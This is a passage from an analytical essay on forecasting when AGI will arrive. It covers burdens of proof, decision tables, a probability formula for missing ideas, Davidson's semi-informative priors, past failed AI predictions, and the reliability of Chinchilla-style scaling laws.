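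That prediction has held up well. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing AI already counts as AGI, while most forecasters are still trying to predict when it will arrive. But Yudkowsky also expected that people would not feel free to say AGI might be ten years away until very shortly before it arrived. Laboratory leaders have been giving much earlier dates for some time, so unless AGI is very close, he was wrong about that.

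Ben Landau-Taylor's *Against AGI Timelines* goes further. In his summary, the history of technology shows "you can't time things like this". One reader agreed with most of the essay but objected to calling someone overconfident for giving AGI an 80% chance within ten years. The reader wrote that there is no default forecast that a person needs special confidence to reject.

Nobody can avoid the problem by declining to give a probability. But a forecast that gives an 80% chance of AGI within ten years leaves only 20% for every later date and for the possibility that AGI never arrives. It is a stronger claim than a wide forecast, so it needs more evidence.

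### How heavy the burden is

In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky asks how good a forecast has to be before people should take it seriously. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. By transformative AI he meant, in particular, AI that can automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology.

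A common reaction to such numbers is that they are too wild to believe without extremely strong arguments. Karnofsky suggests that people who react like this usually have a simple comparison in mind that makes the claim look unlikely. If a founder says their startup will be the next Google, the comparison is with the huge number of startups that weren't. It gives a prior, and the founder then has to show what is different about this one. Karnofsky tries several comparisons for AI:

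- **Most centuries are not the most important one.** Because he expected AI to transform the world, Karnofsky gave this century a 15–30% chance of being the most important in history. A simple count of past and future centuries gives between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. He argues that we live unusually early in history and in a period of unusually fast growth, but this only gets him to about 1 in 1,000, so he accepts that he still has a burden to meet.
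- **People have tried for decades and failed.** The attempt is still young, and the next few decades will contain much of all the effort anyone has ever made. A model that uses little more than this information gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036.
- **The economy does not change that fast.** World output has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. Karnofsky replies that over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and one model that extends this history predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He doesn't put much weight on those dates.
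- **People have overhyped AI before.** He finds that expectations of human-level AI were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but that after about 1973 few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

Holden Karnofsky concludes that a well-researched forecast doesn't have to overcome an enormous burden of proof. In a 2022 summary, Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, he describes these comparisons as "basically about rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof here".

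This conclusion applies mainly to AI arriving sometime this century. Karnofsky writes that the economic argument makes him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. His essay is therefore a good reply to people who dismiss AGI altogether, but it gives much less support to the view that AGI will probably arrive by 2029.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the debate has since changed. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), she recalls that claiming human-level AI might arrive before 2050 used to be bold and require strong evidence. One essay from 2016 took 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% by 2036. A "short" timeline then meant 10 to 20 years, which is roughly what many well-known sceptics now predict. She concludes that people can no longer dismiss human-level AI as science fiction, and that governments and researchers should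 start preparing.

A reader replied that the burden is still on people with short timelines, citing a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought current approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. Another reported that a room of computational physicists laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them. Toner's window leaves out a good deal of expert opinion, including about half of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Still, most of these people now give AGI a real chance of arriving within 20 years. That supports Toner's case for preparing, but it is little evidence about whether AGI will arrive in the next three years.

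Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, set the heaviest burden of proof in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). They distinguish people who think AI will inevitably transform society from people who think it probably will. The first group includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology's growth levels off but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Fisher and Severini compare this argument with that of the historian Henry Adams, who worked from the doubling rate of coal production. In 1909 Adams predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

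Fisher and Severini cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the second group. He says transformation depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible. He thinks both are likely, but that nobody can guarantee either. Fisher and Severini direct their strongest criticism at claims of inevitability, so it doesn't apply to someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030.

The burden therefore depends on how much a forecast claims, and it can fall on either side. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years. Starting there, someone would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 to reach Demski's earlier figure of 60%. To get down to Benson-Tilsen's 1% would take evidence about 25 times as likely if AGI is not coming in that period as if it is, and to get down to 0.1%, as Yarrow does, about 250 times. Someone who starts at 3% would need a ratio of nearly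 50 to reach 60% but only about 3 to reach 1%. (These forecasts use somewhat different definitions and dates, so the comparison is rough.)

### What a 10% chance justifies

People often argue about the burden of proof for believing a forecast when they really disagree about what to do. These are separate questions, as Benson-Tilsen's position shows. His probability of AGI by 2030 is among the lowest in the debate, yet he writes that everyone should stop immediately and ban AGI, because even a far smaller chance of killing everyone would be an atrocious risk.

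A calculation shows why a low probability can justify preparation. Suppose a government gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within three years and has three options. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Choice | Cost if AGI arrives within three years | Cost if it doesn't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Prepare, and keep long-term work going | 60 | 3 | 8.7 |
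| Give up long-term work in order to prepare | 50 | 20 | 23 |

The expected cost of preparing is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7, so preparing is better than carrying on as before. With these costs, preparing is the better of the two whenever the chance of early AGI is above about 7%. But a minister who announced that AGI would arrive within three years would still have a 90% chance of being wrong. Giving up all long-term work would be the best choice only if the chance of early AGI were above about 63%.

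The middle row assumes that preparation helps. In the comments on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one person rejects the view that a 10% chance is "more than enough" to justify the effort, because money and people that go to AI safety might otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament or better international relations. The commenter also thinks some proposals made in the name of safety, such as racing China or sabotaging other countries' projects, increase the danger. A 10% chance therefore makes preparation worth considering, but someone still has to show that a particular measure would do more good than the alternatives.

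### The cost of planning for the wrong date

Benson-Tilsen entered the dialogue with Demski partly because he thinks people who work on existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. Ord has a similar worry. He wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for an early date, but suspects that specialists in AI risk may already be betting on one. Training students, founding a research field or completing a PhD can take five years or more to have much effect. About ten years ago, Ord met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

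Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have a real impact. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, a smaller loss than many people assume. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time, even after allowing for AI.

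A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* agrees with much of this but thinks most people should still focus on early AGI, because few people are working on it, the world will have changed less by then, and the commenter expects an early arrival to be more dangerous. If early AGI has a 20% chance, work aimed at it has to be more than four times as useful in that case as work aimed at the other 80% would be in those cases. That is possible, but estimates of usefulness are at least as uncertain as the dates.

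Announcing an early date carries risks. Because so many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, Ord expects some people to treat the whole concern as discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully. An early forecast can also bring AGI closer by attracting money and talent. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that companies felt they had to meet. Fisher and Severini similarly warn that belief in transformative AI puts pressure on everyone to build it first.

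One way to reduce these harms is to choose measures that would help no matter when AGI arrives. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that most revisions to forecasts don't matter to someone with a strong plan, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development. That works for some policies, but a student deciding whether to start a five-year PhD needs some idea of when AGI will arrive.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for several scenarios, as military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also recommend deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. If AI could complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is a long way off. Redwood Research forecasts that AI will be able to complete such software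 projects by the end of 2026, at least when the work is easy to check.

Sarma and colleagues would base different decisions on different evidence. Security measures, for example, should depend on what AI can do, while help for workers can respond to actual changes in employment. They acknowledge that if AGI arrives within one to four years, much of this preparation may come too late.

Scenarios also don't show how to divide a budget. A government preparing for both AGI in 2029 and AGI in 2045 needs at least a rough probability of each to decide how much to spend on it.

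## Putting a probability on barriers nobody has named

Much of the dispute over short timelines is about how likely it is that current methods lack something AGI needs and, if they do, how likely researchers are to supply it in time. Nobody can measure these two probabilities, but a simple formula shows which values a forecaster has to accept to reach a given level of confidence. Most of the values below are illustrations, not estimates.

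### A formula for missing ideas

The formula uses three probabilities, all for the same period, such as the next three years:

- *t* is the chance that the trend reaches AGI in the period if nothing essential is missing.
- *b* is the chance that a needed idea is missing.
- *q* is the chance that, if an idea is missing, people find it and make it work in time.

AGI can then arrive in two ways. If nothing is missing, the trend only has to continue for long enough, which contributes (1 − b) × t. If an idea is missing, people have to find it as well, which contributes b × q × t. The total is

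P = t × [1 − b(1 − q)]

With t at 90%, the chance of AGI in the period is:

| | q = 5% | q = 25% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 20% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| b = 50% | 47% | 56% | 68% |
| b = 90% | 13% | 29% | 50% |

A forecast of 60% therefore requires b(1 − q) to be at most one third. Someone who is certain that a missing idea would not be found in time must be at least two-thirds sure that nothing is missing. Someone who gives researchers an even chance of finding it in time can put b as high as two thirds. If q is above two thirds, a forecaster can be certain that an idea is missing and still reach 60%.

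The formula is slightly too favourable to short timelines, because it uses the same t in both cases. If people find the missing idea near the end of the period, the trend has less time left to reach AGI.

Demski would go no higher than 10% if training runs kept growing and nothing else changed, and his final forecast was about 30%. If we treat the 10% as his probability that nothing is missing and AGI arrives on time, and keep t at 90%, the formula implies that b is about 89% and q about 25%. Benson-Tilsen gave the leading companies' current work a less than 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030, but his later figure for AGI from any source was about 0.5–1%. The later figure implies that b is almost 99% or higher and q about 1% or lower.

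Both men think something is probably missing, and much of their disagreement is about how soon anyone will find it. If Demski believed that nobody would find it by 2030, his forecast would fall from 30% to 10%. To reach Benson-Tilsen's overall figure, he would also have to become nearly certain that larger training runs are not enough.

The value of q depends heavily on how many ideas are missing and how they relate. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb gave a discovery as important as the transformer a 25% chance of arriving within three years. If such discoveries come at random at that rate, and AGI needs two of them in order, the chance of both arriving within three years is about 3%. For three in order, it is about 0.3%. But if any one of three possible discoveries would be enough, the chance is about 58%.

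Armstrong and Sotala (2012) make a similar point in *How We're Predicting AI*, their study of past forecasts. They think that AGI would be easier to predict if any one of several insights could lead to it, but that a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming this. Benson-Tilsen expects a sequence of ideas, and Demski expects many possible routes. Neither has shown that he is right, and the choice between these views can change q by a factor of more than 100.

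### What a trend's survival proves

Supporters of short timelines often argue that AI has kept improving despite years of predicted barriers. This record is evidence against some barriers.

Suppose a barrier would stop AI progress at one of 20 successive tenfold increases in computing power, each equally likely, and AI has already passed ten of them. If the barrier certainly exists, it must lie at one of the remaining ten, so the chance of meeting it in the next two is 20%.

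If the barrier had a 50% chance of existing at the start, spread evenly over 20 increases, the chance of meeting it was 2.5% at each one. Passing ten increases without meeting it rules out 25 of the original 100 percentage points. Of the 75 that remain, 5 belong to the next two increases, so the chance of meeting the barrier there is 5/75, or about 7%. The chance that it exists at all has fallen from 50% to about 33%.

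That is a likelihood ratio of only 2, even though the trend has held through ten tenfold increases. The chance of meeting the barrier at the next increase has risen from 2.5% to 3.3%, because fewer places remain where it could be.

Some barriers to AGI would not stop scores from rising, so rising scores do not make those barriers less likely. Chess programs improved for decades until one beat the world champion, but that improvement brought them no closer to holding a conversation.

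Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that nothing is missing, a 25% chance of a barrier that stops progress, and a 25% chance of one that lets scores rise without leading to AGI. The record then changes these numbers as follows:

| | At the start | After 10 increases | After all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| A barrier stops progress | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| Scores rise but do not lead to AGI | 25% | 29% | 33% |

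This person's b falls from 50% to 43%, and it can't fall below 33% however long the trend lasts. To reduce it further, they would need to see AI do something that a system with the gap could not do. Most of the sceptics' arguments concern gaps that would not stop scores from rising. Benson-Tilsen, for example, expects benchmark results to keep improving, so further improvement is consistent with his view.

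### Forecasting from the length of the search

A forecaster can also ignore test scores and ask how long people have been trying to build AGI. Davidson (2021) developed this approach for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the source of the 8% chance of AGI by 2036 that Karnofsky used. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person hears how much time, labour and computing power researchers have spent, and that AGI does not yet exist.

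The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that the event has some fixed but unknown chance of happening each time, and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first. After n failures and no successes, his rule gives the next attempt a chance of

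1 / (n + 2)

By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the rule gives 2021 a chance of 1/66. Each further failure lowers the chance slightly. The probability of 16 more failures, which would take us to the end of 2036, is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The same rule applies to the example of the tenfold increases. Someone who has no idea how long such trends last, and has seen ten increases without a barrier, would give a 15% chance of a barrier in the next two.

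Davidson rejects the 20% figure because Laplace's rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious projects almost never succeed that quickly. He therefore uses a lower first-year chance, which he bases on other technologies. In the version he prefers, if that chance is 1/N, then after n years without success the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n).

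Applying his formula from the end of 2026 also gives a figure for the next three years:

| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI in 2027–2029, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 4% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 1.7% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Davidson's central choice is 1/300. He gets higher probabilities when he counts attempts by researchers' labour or computing power instead of by years, because both have grown so fast that one recent year contains many attempts. Counting by computing power gives 15% by 2036. His final estimate of 8% combines the counts and includes a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. Other inputs he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

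He calls these priors "semi-informative" because they use some common sense about research projects but no evidence about how close AI is to its goal. In 2021 he thought leaving out that evidence made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far less capable than AGI. By 2026 the evidence had changed a great deal, and a forecaster who includes it could arrive at much higher figures than his.

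### Choosing a start date and a comparison

The estimate depends on when the search for AGI began, and there is no single start date. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 9% if the search began in 1956. It is 12% if the search began in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, and 3% if it began around 1650, when philosophers started trying to represent thought in symbols. The search could arguably be dated to 5000 BC, if it includes all attempts by people to automate their work, which gives 0.2%.

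Davidson answers that an ancient year had far less technological progress than a modern one and should count for less. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, he gets 4–5% from the earliest start date. This is a good reply, and it makes the start date a much smaller problem.

The choice of comparison is harder to defend. Davidson considers four groups of projects that AGI might resemble:

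- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years. A cautious reading suggests a first-year chance of 1/300, and an optimistic one 1/50.
- **Technologies that transform work and society.** There have been perhaps two in history, which suggests a chance below 1/130.
- **Major technologies that people were trying to build in 2020.** Few of them are likely to arrive in any one decade, which suggests a chance below 1/100.
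- **Well-known mathematical conjectures.** An unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year.

Davidson describes all four arguments as fairly weak. The first list contains only successes, so he has to guess how much to adjust for fields that failed. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same comparisons would also apply to mind reading, or to medicine that extends life faster than people age. Anyone who finds 8% too high for those technologies needs a reason to treat AGI differently.

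Others object to the model itself. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes the model as a series of yearly trials with a constant chance of success. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replied that there is no clear-cut "first trial", and that its chance of success would have no bearing on later ones anyway. Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success in these models starts much lower, but after a few decades it comes within a factor of two of that of his original model, because they allow for the possibility that only one step is left.

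That result depends on not knowing how many steps remain. Benson-Tilsen thinks several ideas are still missing, so the model doesn't refute him. But it does show that past failure alone is weak evidence for a very low forecast. Davidson concludes that someone who gives AGI much less than 5% by 2036 on the basis of past failure must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. Yarrow's figure of less than 0.1% before the end of 2032 would correspond to a first-year chance below about 1 in 7,000, and Davidson finds it hard to justify anything below 1 in 3,000. Yarrow therefore has to argue from the particular limits of current AI.

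### Constant and peaked forecasts

In Davidson's model, the chance of AGI in each new year changes slowly, while Demski's forecast rises to a peak before 2030 and then falls sharply. The difference is easiest to see in the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already.

Benson-Tilsen compares a constant hazard rate to drawing from an urn once a year, with a 10% chance of success each time. That gives a 27% chance of success within three years and 41% within five. Someone who draws for five years without success still has a 41% chance in the next five, because the urn hasn't changed.

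A 60% chance within five years requires a hazard rate of about 17% a year. Both forecasts below start at that rate, but the second drops to 2% after five years.

| Hazard rate | Chance in the first five years | Chance in the next five, if AGI has not arrived | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 17% | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| 17%, then 2% | 60% | 10% | 64% |

Demski expected a drop because rapid growth in computing power would end and because AGI's absence would cast doubt on deep learning. The second effect can be large. Suppose someone gives deep learning a 70% chance of being sufficient, and an 85% chance of producing AGI by 2030 if it is, for an overall chance of about 60%. If 2030 passes without AGI, the probability that deep learning is sufficient falls from 70% to 26%.

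Benson-Tilsen objected that this treats one or two more tenfold increases in computing power as almost certainly what AGI needs. He argued that AGI might instead need anywhere from a little to a great deal more work on algorithms, and that forecasters who are unsure how much is needed should spread the probability over many years. Demski replied that his uncertainty about the necessary computing power is smooth, and that the sudden drop comes only from the end of rapid growth in spending.

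Both can be partly right. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any of the next ten tenfold increases in computing power, and that companies achieve one every two years until 2030 and one every ten years afterwards. AGI then has a 5% chance of arriving in each year before 2030 and a 1% chance in each year after it. So the yearly probability can peak even when the forecaster spreads it evenly across the increases. But a 5% yearly chance adds up to only 25% over five years, and to reach 60% a forecaster must think AGI will probably arrive within the next two or three increases.

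Demski's reply also fits his first forecast better than his last. By the end of the dialogue, about two thirds of his 30% depended on new methods rather than larger training runs. Less money would slow the search for new methods but not end it in 2030, so this part of the forecast should fall more gradually.

### Predictions that came too early

The history of AI offers some evidence about how often ideas were missing and how long people took to find them. In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, made its best-known early forecasts, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics considered beautiful, and that most theories in psychology would take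 the form of computer programs or statements about programs.

A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after the 1967 deadline. The other predictions missed the deadline too. Simon and Newell had helped write a program that found proofs of theorems, and they knew of other people's programs that played checkers or composed music, but they admitted that there were still very few successful examples. They concluded that the range of problems machines could handle would match the human range "in a visible future". Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without defining the words. Simon (1998) was still advising people who asked about the predictions to read the whole article for the reasons.

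Those reasons included a method that worked on small problems and seemed general. James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, later blamed the disappointing results of such methods on the combinatorial explosion, the extremely fast growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. His survey for Britain's main science funder is the core of the collection *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

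For example, there are about 3.6 million ways to put ten items in order, and about 2.4 billion billion ways to order 20. If a computer can check every order of ten items in a given time, a machine a million times faster can manage only 15 in that time. Lighthill wrote that this growth quickly cancelled out any gain from more powerful computers. Programs succeeded only when people had given them a great deal of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem.

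He judged that recognising handwriting was completely out of reach, that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had achieved nothing, and that machine translation was the most notorious disappointment. Computers now do all three well. But he was mostly assessing the methods of his time and the prospects for the 1970s, and he was right about both. Some scientists had told him in 1972 that an all-purpose machine with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s.

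John McCarthy, another founder of the field, replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* blames the failed predictions on people who had invented a general scheme for solving problems and believed that any human ability would fit into it. If they had been right about their schemes, he writes, they might have met their dates. In terms of the formula, they set b close to zero because their method looked general, but a good deal was missing.

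Experts have overlooked missing ideas, but they have also believed an idea was necessary when it was not. McCarthy thought master-level chess would probably have to wait until people could flexibly put general patterns of position into programs. Programs reached that level largely by searching faster.

### The long road to driverless cars

McCarthy also wrote that driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would definitely require AI, and that the techniques were not nearly ready. In 2004 the American military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and the best one covered seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course. The main problem then seemed solved to many people.

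In 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. In 2020, 15 years after the successful desert race, Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. By 2026 driverless taxis were an ordinary service in several American cities, but they still could not go everywhere a human driver can.

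Driverless cars are a useful precedent for q, which covers both finding an idea and making it work. Developers had an impressive demonstration early on and then spent many years on rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A car that fails in one such situation can kill someone, so the standard was unusually high. AI that writes software or does research can fail more often and still be useful, so its developers may need less time to get from a demonstration to a working product.

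### What a collection of old forecasts can show

A few famous failures may not be typical, so Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made from 1950 onwards. Of the predictions they classed as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that every forecaster should be much less certain.

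The conclusion about experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the paper's public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they agreed that this was an error. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by occupation, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

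AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* keeps 65 predictions after removing duplicates and doubtful entries. Predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far in the future. People who chose to make public predictions tended to give dates about ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys. This is a reason to discount bold public forecasts, including recent ones.

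The collection is weak evidence about whether today's short forecasts are right. Until AGI arrives, every prediction of it is either wrong or still open, so we would see a list of failures even if the next prediction were correct. The median predicted date in the collection was 2030, so many of these forecasts could still come true. Few of its forecasters predicted AGI within two or three years, as some laboratory leaders do now.

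Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" has held up better. People can often predict how long a large but familiar job will take, but they are much worse at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Armstrong and Sotala thought its age hinted that a proof was probably not close, but that any estimate would need very wide margins. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI.

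They add that a missing idea for AGI is harder to forecast than a proof, because mathematicians at least know what they are trying to prove. If finding the idea were like solving one of the conjectures in Davidson's comparison, q would be about 2% over three years, but that rate comes from a time when people searched without help from AI.

### How long barriers have lasted

Many recent barriers have fallen much faster than chess or driving did. Sarma and colleagues note that AI often reaches the top of a leading benchmark within two years of the benchmark's release. The tasks below come from both the earlier and the more recent period.

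| Task | When someone set it or called it out of reach | When AI did it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | 1957 | 1997 | 40 years |
| Drive a car in ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel | 1973 | 2020, in one area | 47 years |
| Solve most of the first ARC-AGI puzzles | 2019 | 2024 | 5 years |
| Score over 90% on the MATH problems | 2021 | 2024 | 3 years |
| Answer LeCun's question about an object on a moving table | 2022 | 2023 | 1 year |
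| Solve most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 2025 | 2026 | 1 year |
| Learn from 100 million words as well as a child does | 2023 | Not yet | Over 3 years so far |

Three of these seven tasks took three years or less, but the tasks are not a random sample, so that share is not an estimate of q. The short waits are all recent, and researchers now have far more money, colleagues and computing power than Simon or McCarthy had, which is a reason to expect shorter waits in future. The short waits also all concern written tests with clear answers, which are easier to work on than a whole job such as driving.

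The forecast depends heavily on the choice of precedent. A forecaster who sets b at 90% and looks mainly at chess and driving might put q at 5%, which gives a 13% chance of AGI in the period. A forecaster with the same b who looks mainly at recent benchmarks might put q at 50%, which raises the chance of AGI to 50%.

Every barrier in the table had a name, so researchers knew what to work on. They can't work on a barrier that nobody has noticed, and noticing it may take years. This suggests a lower q for unnamed barriers than for named ones. On the other hand, developers didn't have to solve LeCun's problem separately. They trained a larger and better general-purpose model, and it could answer his question.

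## What scaling laws predict and where they stop

Researchers had been fitting scaling laws for prediction error since 2020, so developers had good reason to expect a larger model to do better on problems like LeCun's. Short-timeline forecasts extend these laws into a longer argument that more computing power lowers prediction error, lower error brings success at more tasks, and success at enough tasks amounts to AGI. The link between computing power and error is well established, but the link between error and success at particular tasks is much weaker, and no scaling law covers the step from tasks to AGI.

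### From computing power to prediction error

Researchers measure prediction error as loss. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 100% gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 14% gives a loss of about 2.

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes at DeepMind and fitted

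L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

- L is the average loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because several words could reasonably come next in most sentences.
- A / N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets how large it is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
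- B / D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from limited training data, with B and β playing the same roles.

Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>0.28</sup> ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

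A larger model and more text could lower this loss by at most about 0.25. Training takes computing power of roughly 6 × N × D, so a model ten times as large with ten times as much text needs 100 times as much. That increase lowers the loss by about 6%, to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase lowers it by about 3%.

Hoffmann and colleagues had concluded that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text with the same computing power. Chinchilla was over four times as large as any model they had used to fit the formula, and it did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, as they had predicted.

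The constants are less secure than the general pattern. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the positions and colours of points on a published graph. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. A corrected fit gives E = 1.82 and different values for the other constants:

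| Parameters | Training tokens | Computing power (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but the corrected one leaves about a third less room for improvement beyond it. Nobody has directly measured E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so any statement about the limit of pretraining depends on extending a curve well past the data.

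The predicted fall in loss also depends on the formula used. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys studies that leave out E and fit a simple power law. Nearly all of them find that loss falls roughly as computing power to the power of −0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. For a hundredfold increase in computing power from Chinchilla's level, the simple law predicts a 21% fall in loss, compared with 6% from the published formula. The simple law also implies that a model could eventually predict text perfectly, which is impossible.

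*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the paper that started this line of work, reports that its own laws eventually contradict each other. Far beyond the tested sizes, the law for computing power predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows, so at least one must fail before then. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes their full set of runs well, but that its predictions get much worse when researchers fit it to low-compute runs and use it for runs with far more compute.

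### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted shortly after GPT-4's training began what the model's final loss would be, and the prediction was very accurate. The company fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, then used it to predict the loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. The prediction may have held across such a wide gap because OpenAI had built its training system so that small and large runs would behave alike.

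The company also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Researchers can't fit a trend to a success rate that is too low to measure, so the method worked for abilities that smaller models already had to some degree. The disputed question about AGI is whether larger models will gain abilities that smaller ones show no sign of.

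GPT-4's exam results show how uneven progress can be between two models. GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored around the 90th. On an advanced high-school calculus exam, the score rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. Both models scored 2 on the English literature exam and stayed below the 5th percentile in programming contests. A forecaster could not infer from a single loss figure that calculus would improve greatly and literature would not improve at all.

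Loss cannot do this because it is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and a new model gives the right token there a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The average loss falls by only

ln(0.90 / 0.01) / 10,000 ≈ 0.00045

A model could learn to do something important while its loss fell too little to show on a graph. A much larger fall might come entirely from better guesses about punctuation and common phrases.

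### How a scoring rule can create a jump

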